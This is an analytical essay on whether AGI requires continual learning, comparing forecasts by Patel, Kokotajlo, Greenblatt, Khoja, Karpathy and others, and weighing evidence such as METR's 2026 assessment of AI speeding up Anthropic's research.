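It breaks the capabilities in each scenario into separate indicators, including language, problem solving, creativity, physical manipulation, and "knowledge, learning and memory". This suits the question better than a single index, because learning can lag while the rest improve. A plateau would leave AI's ability to learn after release roughly where it is, while systems that broadly surpassed people would presumably have to learn at least as well as people do. The two middle scenarios are harder to interpret, because AI could get steadily better at language and problem solving for years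 and still forget each day's work.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five core scenarios with two endings each, based on how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In the fast scenarios, automated research drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, while in the gradual ones progress plateaus and companies build narrower systems for particular uses.

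Continual learning could help determine which side of that divide the world ends up on. A general-purpose agent that works without supervision has to adapt to each new workplace, whereas developers can prepare a narrow system in advance for its one use. But the fast side begins with automated research, as *AI 2027* does, so there too research could speed up before AI can learn any job.

The table lists the scenarios that describe how their AIs learn. The dates in *AI 2027* and the 2032 scenario are when events happen in the plot, not median forecasts of when continual learning will arrive.

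| Scenario | Date of arrival | Mechanism | Cause or by-product of faster research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: Agent-2 | January 2027 | Daily weight updates from the previous day's data | Mainly a cause, though Agent-1 helps with the training |
| *AI 2027*: Agent-3 | March 2027 | Shared vector memory, and training on the results of costly reasoning | Both: automated researchers help find the methods, which then speed up research |
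| *AI 2027*: Agent-4 | September 2027 | More efficient learning algorithms and continuous online training | By-product at first, then a cause of further acceleration |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*: fast branch | April 2033 | Brain-like algorithms, about 1,000 times as data-efficient | By-product |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*: slow branch | Early 2033 | Deployed copies learn on the job and pool what they learn | Cause of automated research, but only after automated coding |
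| Sable | Undated, present from the start | Humanlike long-term memory | Neither: it is a premise |

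## Who makes continual learning a requirement, and what dates do they give?

Several forecasters make continual learning a condition for AGI or for a milestone close to it, and their dates run from the end of 2028 to the mid-2030s. The dates differ partly because the forecasters require different amounts of learning. One test is whether an AI can repeat a phone number two days later, and another is whether it can become a good employee in six months.

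### Patel's two dates

In June, Patel (2025) gave the dates on which he would bet at even odds for two milestones. The first, for 2028, is an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form. The second, for 2032, is an AI that learns any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His imagined video editor is an example of the second.

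Only the 2032 milestone requires continual learning. The 2028 milestone, doing taxes, is a long and fiddly project, but it takes only a week. He doubts that date because the task depends on computer use, where an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and developers have no large stock of recorded computer use to train on. He also thinks simple-looking ideas take a long time to get working. By his count, OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to its reasoning model o1. The four years between his dates aren't a clean measure of what learning on the job adds, because the 2032 milestone covers every white-collar job and the 2028 one covers a single task.

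Patel bases his case for the requirement on his experience of spending over 100 hours building small language-model tools to tidy his podcast's transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they didn't improve with practice. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained why, the model's next suggestion was often good, but by the end of the session the improvement was gone. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

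He didn't expect written notes to fix this. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Notes should work better in coding, which is mostly text. But even there, Anthropic's Claude Code often undid a hard-won optimisation after summarising a session, because the summary left out the reason for it.

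Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each kind of task. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled.

He gives much less support for the specific date of 2032. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier. He also thinks the yearly chance of AGI will fall sharply after 2030, because the computation used in training has been growing more than fourfold a year and can't sustain that rate.

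A median that falls just after such a slowdown is sensitive to the probability assigned to the years before it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of humanlike learning by the end of 2030 is 40% and rises by five percentage points a year after that. The median is then the end of 2032. If the chance by the end of 2030 is 30% instead, the median moves to the end of 2034.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that he also had a median of roughly 2032 for "things going crazy", but he thought something other than the lack of learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, agents couldn't yet match what people could do in three hours, which he attributed to general confusion and poor agentic skills. Time horizons on METR's tasks have since passed three hours without any breakthrough in continual learning, which supports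 him on that point.

Greenblatt thought a little extra training would probably be enough for the podcast tasks. He attributed the rest of the gap to AIs being worse than people at judging whether they have done something well and learning less from each example, though both weaknesses were improving. He warned that an AI that matched people at learning from each example would have effects far beyond ordinary jobs. He estimated a human lifetime of learning at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, with similar computation, would therefore quickly become vastly superhuman. If so, AGI does not need to learn "as quickly as a human".

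Kokotajlo gave the same ability even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to bring it forward.

### The December restatement

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. That range, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, includes his earlier median, so it isn't clearly a later forecast. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and he thought it would be real progress. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which still had plenty of room to improve five years after GPT-3.

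Patel's expectations about what would follow changed more. In June he had thought that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become something like a superintelligence by pooling what its copies learned in different jobs. In December he expected the first version of this ability to be partial and rival companies to copy it soon. He also expected diminishing returns, since the first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a great deal but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

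He now predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but wouldn't have automated all knowledge work. He said he would then be pointing to some other missing ability. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI that can completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in "the next decade or two". His forecast treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, so the date he gives for continual learning is only the earliest that AGI could arrive.

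Patel also gave a better example of why developers can't just train a model for a job in advance. A biologist told him she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel argues that building a separate training process for every such task isn't worth the effort. A model that could learn a laboratory's style from a folder of labelled slides could do this task without any lasting update, but much of the biologist's other work would have no such set of examples.

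### A definition of AGI that tests memory

Patel's milestone is hard to score because no one has agreed how much an editor should understand after six months. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for it, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test results.

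The definition covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Of the 43 points it lost, 10 were for long-term memory storage, 7 for speed, 6 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 4 for auditory processing, 3 for reasoning and 1 for general knowledge. Long-term memory storage was the only ability on which both models scored zero.

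Four of the ten points for memory storage are for linking unrelated pieces of information, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and three are for exact recall. In one test, the AI reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In others, it has to repeat a phone number, encrypt a message with a cipher it learned two days earlier, or keep using the Oxford comma a week after a user asked for it.

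Hendrycks and colleagues require a separate session for each of these tests, with external tools such as internet search turned off. These rules explain the zeros, since a model with fixed weights can't rely on its context window. The researchers call the use of long contexts a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and say it becomes too inefficient for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

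The total can be misleading, since an AI could score 90% and still forget everything overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the results using averages in which high scores can't make up for low ones. For instance, GPT-5's four working memory subscores have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9, because one of them is zero. A zero for memory storage lowers an overall score in the same way.

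### The dates from that definition

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the essay reappeared on Substack, he added a note that the latest models had made him more confident in these dates.

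Khoja's forecast depends on progress on memory. Memory storage is worth 10% of the score, so even a model with full marks for everything else would need more than half of those points to exceed 95%. Khoja must therefore see at least a 50% chance of that much progress by the end of 2028, and presumably a higher one, since the other gaps have to close too.

Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, not a paradigm shift such as the pretrained transformer. They still call it the gap with the most uncertain timing.

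o1 appears in both forecasts, with opposite lessons. To Patel it shows how slowly even a simple idea becomes a working product. To Khoja and Hiscott it shows how much one ordinary breakthrough can do. The two readings are compatible: a breakthrough that took two years from October 2025 would arrive in late 2027, in time for Khoja's median.

The four-year gap between Khoja's median and Patel's may also come more from differences in how hard their tests are than from disagreement about research. An AI could remember the story, the phone number and the cipher and still be a poor video editor. The tests include applying a user's corrections and repeating a new procedure, but these are small parts of the score, and none of the memory tests measures whether the AI gets better at a job over months. Full marks for memory would therefore be good evidence that an AI retains what it learns, but only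 weak evidence that it learns efficiently.

It is hard to say how close newer models are. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside agent software, but he doesn't give it a score. The score would depend heavily on whether an examiner counts the agent's own notes file as an external tool. A model with fixed weights can easily remember a phone number if the notes are allowed, but should still get zero without them, however much better it is at everything else.

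### Longer waits, and requirements without dates

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a later date. In October 2025 he said that useful agents would take about a decade. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern, a point the blogger Simon Willison (2025) emphasised when quoting the interview. Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among several problems, along with insufficient intelligence, weak handling of images and sound, and poor computer use. He estimated a decade for solving all of them, so 2035 is closer to a date for solving the last problem than for continual learning alone.

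According to Transformer, Karpathy has said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Four such papers would take eight years if one appeared every two years. At one a year, they would take four years, which would put the solution ahead of Patel's median.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, makes the stronger claim that AGI will probably have to resemble the human brain much more than today's language models do. In his account, about 90% of the brain starts out with essentially random connections and learns everything from experience. The other 10% is hard-wired and provides instincts and drives, including the curiosity that helps babies learn quickly. A machine built this way would have no separate training stage, because its whole working life would be a single training run. It might reach expert level in much less time than the decades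 people need.

If Byrnes is right, continual learning will come with the new algorithm, and giving language models better notes or longer contexts won't bring it closer. He gives well over a 50% chance that people will eventually build brain-like AGI, but he doesn't attach a date to that estimate. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch.

Byrnes also answers the claim that companies are merely slow to adopt AI. In a passage that Patel quotes, he points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy at once, and says that AGI would too. By this argument, slow adoption is evidence that AI lacks some ability, and an obvious candidate is the ability to learn unfamiliar work. The comparison is less convincing where law or liability requires a person to do the job.

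Other writers include continual learning in a list of requirements. The UK's AI Security Institute names "continual learning post-deployment" as one of eight indicators of progress on limitations that AI may have to overcome before AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) is firmer, including learning without catastrophic forgetting among the problems that researchers must largely solve before anyone can credibly claim AGI. It lists learning from limited data separately. These lists don't imply a date unless someone also estimates how long each problem will take to solve.

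The table shows how much the dated forecasts differ in what they ask of AI.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja, in Khoja and Hiscott | Score above 95% on ten cognitive abilities, including more than half the memory points | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
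| Patel, December 2025 | Learn continually at a human level | Possibly another 5 to 10 years (end of 2030 to end of 2035) |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Work like an employee or intern | About 2035 |

### What safety researchers expect

The 2026 survey of AI safety researchers covered both whether continual learning is required and when it will arrive. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30%. One respondent expected such agents to take 10 to 15 years.

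The survey also asked whether the first transformative AI would be a continual learner, defining transformative AI as AI that can do, by itself, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Four of six respondents put the chance above 50%, three of them above 70%. Someone who considered continual learning strictly necessary should have answered close to 100%. The other two respondents put the chance at 50% or lower, even though the definition covers many jobs that people learn by doing.

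The two sets of answers are compatible, because a respondent could expect transformative AI to take longer than three years, or expect one company to build a continual learner well before such agents are widespread.

This survey is too small to support a consensus date. Ten people took part, one of whom asked the organisers not to present their answers, and every question was optional. The named respondents include students as well as researchers such as Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's first timeline model. The organisers describe the survey as fairly low-effort. Answers to each forecasting question ranged over 70 percentage points, so a few more respondents could easily have changed the majorities.

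### Did anyone solve it in 2026?

The boldest prediction came from Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who said in December 2025 that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a few months earlier that it might not be as difficult as it seemed. Transformer reports that this made some people online wonder whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't.

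Google had published two promising designs by then. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning gives a model fast weights, which change at once, and slow weights, which protect older knowledge. But HOPE, Google's Nested Learning model, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Google also hadn't tested whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

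Liu's own standard is much higher than Mowshowitz's. An AI with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting the old. Mowshowitz requires only that skill files and context work well enough, and in February 2026 he thought it would be clear within the year that they did. Agents that consult notes from earlier projects, as Ball's did that month, go a long way towards meeting Mowshowitz's standard but fall far short of Liu's.

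Tests of newer models mostly show progress within a session. In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as it played and wrote new tools for itself. It had scored 62.7% on the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for managing its memory. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that this learning "dies with the run". METR and *EdgeBench* also start each attempt from scratch, so their results can't show whether Douglas was right. No public evidence shows that he was by Liu's standard, though a weak version of continual learning, broadly defined, already existed when he made the prediction.

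The choice of definition has the same effect on claims about AGI. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to Astra. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Forrester concluded that Astra was "competent AGI" under a definition it says it wrote in August 2025. The definition's first stage requires useful work in one domain under close supervision, and an AI that improves its actions using contextual memory and self-criticism. Learning within a session is enough to meet that second requirement. Forrester sells advice to companies planning for AI, so its verdict is weak evidence that anything fundamental has changed. A system that kept nothing after each run would score zero for memory storage under the Hendrycks definition and couldn't exceed 90% overall, however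 well it played the games.

A definition of AGI can also leave out learning completely. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. An AI that retained nothing from one day to the next could meet that definition if it made enough profit.

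## Could AI research be automated before continual learning is solved?

A forecaster can believe that AGI requires continual learning and still expect AGI within a few years, if they think AI can take over AI research without it. The automated researchers would then solve continual learning sooner than people would. If AI needs continual learning before it can do research, people have to solve it themselves at something like their usual pace. Much of the difference between short and long forecasts comes from disagreement over whether automating AI research requires continual learning.

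### Kokotajlo's reply to Patel

Kokotajlo made the case for the shortcut in June 2025, in a comment on Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website. He found that the two of them agreed about most things. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028, which he thought roughly corresponded to Patel's tax-filing AI. Their one serious disagreement was over learning on the job, where Patel's median was 2032 and his own was the end of 2028. His reasoning has four steps:

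1. AI automates coding before it can learn on the job as flexibly as a person.
2. Automated coding speeds up the search for better algorithms, which leads to fully automated AI research and a further speed-up.
3. Flexible learning on the job is among the innovations that faster research can deliver.
4. An innovation that seems due in 2032 therefore arrives in the same year as the automation.

Kokotajlo's argument assumes that the AIs doing this research will have a crude form of continual learning. He expected developers to add a training run on new data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real jobs. He called this a "janky unprincipled solution" that better methods would replace.

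It also requires a large speed-up. Early 2028 to the end of 2032 is almost five years of research at the ordinary pace, so finishing within 2028 would require research to go at least five times as fast on average. If research went only twice as fast, the same work would take until mid-2030, which is still well before Patel's date but no longer in 2028. Both figures assume that research on this problem speeds up as much as research on any other.

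### Can scale make up for slow learning?

Greenblatt, replying to the same essay, also expected fully automated AI research before AI matched the best people at learning on the job. He thought developers could get around poor data efficiency by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and training one model on far more data than any person sees and then copying it many times.

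Patel concedes much of this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). If a person had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training, but an AI company can spread that cost over billions of sessions.

Greenblatt warns that an AI with human learning efficiency would quickly become vastly superhuman. This implies that an automated researcher needs far less than human-level learning, so AI research could be automated before AI reaches that level.

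This shows that efficient learning would be sufficient, but it doesn't settle which comes first. If researchers discovered a brain-like learning algorithm next year, continual learning would arrive before automated research and probably cause it. Greenblatt's order, in which automated research comes first, is more likely only if existing methods can gradually improve to the level of a good researcher.

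Someone can agree with Kokotajlo that AI research will be automated before continual learning is solved without sharing his date. Greenblatt's median, for example, was about 2032. A short forecast also requires research to be automated soon.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a related argument about data. Once AI has overtaken people, developers can no longer draw on human examples, which might make every step of progress take 50% longer. But if each step was already going to be quicker than the last, it still would be, because every step is delayed by the same proportion. The essay separately expects that the first AIs to match people at AI research will generalise less well and learn less efficiently from data, but will have advantages such as speed and number of copies. The reasoning about data applies to these weaknesses only if they slow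 every step by about the same proportion, so it doesn't cover a missing ability that stops progress at one particular point.

### The circularity objection

Patel gave his main objection to the plan in December 2025. He had heard people say that companies were using clumsy training methods only to build an automated researcher, and that a million copies of "automated Ilya" (Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder) would then work out how to learn from experience. He compared this to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He said people had sought the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn would find it.

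The objection is strongest if research is itself learned by doing. A new researcher can read the literature in months but may need years to learn which results to trust and which ideas will still work in a larger model. An AI that can't build up this experience would never develop that judgment. Automating research would then require continual learning, which automated research is supposed to discover.

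In a discussion of Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, one reader also called the argument circular. Another replied that an inefficient system could still find an efficient method by chance, which would be "just an expensive search". The first reader answered that evolution had found efficient learning by building a different kind of system, not by running an inefficient one harder.

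The second reader seems right about the logic. An AI doesn't need to learn efficiently to design something that does. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't have beaten him themselves. The reply about evolution concerns what the solution will look like, and an AI could in principle design a very different system. The remaining practical question is how much accumulated experience the search requires, and whether AI can get it some other way.

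One way to make up for AIs' lack of continual learning is to keep people, who do learn continually, on the research team. The circularity objection applies only to research done entirely by AIs, and research could become much faster before that point. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for missing this possibility.

Relying on people limits the speed-up, however. If human judgement takes up a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times as fast. Kokotajlo's original date therefore allows for about this much human work, but only if the AIs do the rest in almost no time.

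People disagree about how much of AI research depends on experience. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks that take a person a few hours, which is within the time horizons that METR had measured by then. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball writes that near-term automation assumes that the work consists largely of things like optimising software and designing and testing experiments, and that a great deal of it can be reduced to software engineering.

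Both accounts are persuasive about the tasks that fill researchers' hours, but less persuasive about how researchers choose which three-hour task to do next. A researcher with ten years of experience may be valuable mainly for making that choice well.

Patel also argued that the companies' behaviour shows they don't expect to have an automated researcher soon. If they did, they wouldn't pay experts to help teach their models skills it wouldn't need, such as making PowerPoint slides. This is weak evidence, because companies need revenue while they build an automated researcher, and they can sell models with office skills now. A company unsure of its plan to automate research would also have good reason to teach its models those skills.

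### Skills that nobody can practise in a simulator

Patel discussed the learning problem further in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published later in June 2026. He begins with the puzzle that AI has improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item from a website.

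His explanation is that a skill also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but they can't have a thousand agents practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, and he expects that to work once AI can write good ones by itself.

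Other skills have no such solution. To learn to win elections or build a business, an AI has to act in the real world, may wait months or years for a result, and can't repeat the same situation with one decision changed. Such experience is scarce, so the AI has to learn a lot from each attempt.

Existing methods are very bad at learning from little data. Patel estimates that a person sees or hears about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. He doesn't expect larger models to close the gap, because under one well-known scaling law, even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed to predict text equally well only about tenfold. Some of his readers objected that predicting text is a poor test of learning, since people are bad at it too, and that a small improvement in prediction might lead to a large improvement in useful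 skills.

Longer tasks make the shortage of feedback worse. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens, counting input and output, for each task in one of its test suites. If the only feedback on such an attempt were whether it succeeded, developers would get at most one bit from it.

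Patel concludes that AI must learn from its deployment and that the lessons have to go into the weights. He thinks that a context that kept growing as the AI worked with more users would become unmanageable, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise, just as forgetting details seems to help people. He says that serving users takes between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computation and currently does little to improve the model.

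Patel also gives the companies' counter-argument that if a new employee takes six months to become productive, a company could perhaps fit those six months into the context window. At the 2,000 words an hour that Patel uses for his lifetime estimate, six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, comes to two million words. That is nearly three million tokens, not far above the one to two million that several models can already take in. But an agent can get through much more text than this on a single task, and a model may use a long context badly. Patel cites a remark by Amodei that performance can suffer when developers serve a model at longer contexts than they trained it on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

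Patel's argument about simulators gives less reason to expect delays in automating AI research than in automating most other work. Code runs in identical copies, small experiments finish quickly, and a computer can score many of the results. There are important exceptions, such as the largest training runs, which a company can't repeat a thousand times to find out which early decision was the mistake. Even so, existing training methods suit AI research much better than politics or running a shop. By Patel's own reasoning, AI could therefore automate AI research while still unable to learn most jobs.

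### How Patel changed his mind

By November 2026 Patel had come close to saying this himself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion, quotes Patel comparing AI research to the kind of mathematics that AI is now extremely good at. Both, he says, reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and produce checkable results. He told viewers that AI as good as the best human researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months, according to Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

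The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that he also predicts AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Those fields include politics and business, which he had said in June nobody could practise in a simulator. He presumably expects automated research to find a way for AI to learn them, a step he had called implausible eleven months earlier.

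Patel's change of mind removes much of his original disagreement with Kokotajlo about whether AI research could be automated before continual learning is solved. It also makes Patel's 2032 date for learning on the job a poor guide to what he now believes. The change isn't independent evidence that the shortcut of automating research first will work, but he had been one of its best-known critics, and he was responding to real progress.

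His comparison with mathematics still doesn't fully hold. A proof is either valid or not, but a new learning method might work in a small model and fail in a large one, or its benefits might appear only after months of deployment. If the test of continual learning is whether an AI becomes a good employee after six months, then the research needed to achieve it has some of the slow feedback that Patel described in June. Researchers could look for quicker tests that predict the six-month result, but they would have to validate those tests.

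### Are notes and long contexts enough for research?

The claim that AI can automate research before continual learning is solved depends on substitutes for it. The most concrete report that such substitutes work is Ball's February 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.6 consulting his earlier projects. That same month, Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would be good enough.

Mowshowitz had already defended this position in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his June 2025 reply to Patel. To stop Claude Code undoing optimisations, he suggested writing the reason for each one in a code comment, as human programmers do. For tasks that depended on Patel's personal style, he proposed giving the model a set of good examples at the start. He guessed that about ten such tricks together would solve most of the problem, although he hadn't tested them.

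These methods suit AI research better than video editing because AI research leaves behind code, experiment logs, failed runs and written discussions that an agent can search. An AI can therefore find much of what a colleague learned last month, even if it took no part in the work. The main thing missing from the records is judgement, such as why an experienced researcher distrusted a promising graph.

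The measured results don't yet show how much notes can help, because *EdgeBench* and GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 games tested learning only within a run. Ball's example does extend from one project to another, but it is one user's impression of a useful assistant. A better test would give the same new research problems to two copies of the same model, one with notes from six months at the company and one without, and compare both with an experienced employee. If the notes closed most of the gap with the employee, the case that AI research can be automated before continual learning is solved would be much stronger.

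Mowshowitz replied to Patel that most of the two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 went on having the idea for o1 and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months. He meant this as a reason for optimism, but if he is right, an AI that could implement the idea instantly would have saved only about four of the 24 months. Faster coding might also have shortened the rest of that time by letting researchers try more ideas, though how much depends on whether they lacked experiments or good judgement.

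### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up AI research before it can learn on the job as a person does. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk wrote it after working with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they had access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

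Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speedup. METR attributed most of it to AI, which researchers were using mainly as an assistant.

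Algorithmic progress could have sped up by more than 1.9-fold. If growth in computing power had supplied half of the earlier progress and continued at the same rate, algorithms would have to be improving 2.8 times as fast to produce the overall 1.9-fold speed-up. This is still less than the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo's original date required, but he expected that speed-up only after AI had automated coding.

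METR's result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The acceleration is clearer in the unreleased models. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

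There are several reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics object to the lack of rigour, due largely to Anthropic's redactions, and argue that the company's progress seems to come from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR's statement about training computation answers part of the second objection, but companies also use chips to run experiments and the AIs that help with them.

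Staff surveys add very little evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If the employees were even roughly right, most of their extra output wasn't speeding up progress on the index.

METR's findings support only part of Kokotajlo's second step, because they don't show that AI can replace researchers, who still provide the experience that the AIs lack. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

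They are also little evidence of whether faster research will solve continual learning. A company could double its rate of progress on easily checked tasks by building more practice environments, without getting any closer to an AI that learns from scarce experience. Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving the speed-up, so outsiders can't rule this out.

Companies' statements have become bolder. In a filing before its stock market debut, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said his company was starting on the same path. The companies agree with METR about the direction, but they are assessing themselves.

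Results on OpenAI's research tasks give less support to the idea that coding and research will soon be fully automated. In October, its agents still failed most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and Naam's reading of the trend also counts against an early date. In June, Patel thought software engineers often faced problems far from anything in a model's training, and he was willing to bet that demand for them would be higher in 2028. This evidence suggests that automation may take longer, but it doesn't show that continual learning must come first.

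### Does the speed-up have to sustain itself?

Much of the debate about automated research is about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly than the last. Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

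These findings could undermine Kokotajlo's forecast of a rapid takeoff, but his argument about continual learning only requires research to speed up for long enough to make one discovery. A temporary acceleration might be enough if efficient learning depends on a single idea that somebody could find with a few thousand more experiments. If it instead requires a long series of improvements, each harder than the last, diminishing returns could cancel most of the speed-up before AI learned to do an ordinary job.

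## How far do forecast dates move under different assumptions?

No published timeline model seems to let its users switch continual learning on and off. The AI Futures Project leaves its effect to forecasters' intuition, and compute-based models have no term for it. Anyone who wants to know how many years continual learning adds to or subtracts from a forecast has to estimate that separately.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the ten estimates to get a 0.4% chance by 2043. They gave a 40% chance that people will invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans. Raising that to 100% would bring the overall chance to 1%. They gave a 16% chance that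 running an AGI will be cheap enough, and raising that to 100% instead would bring the overall chance to 2.5%.

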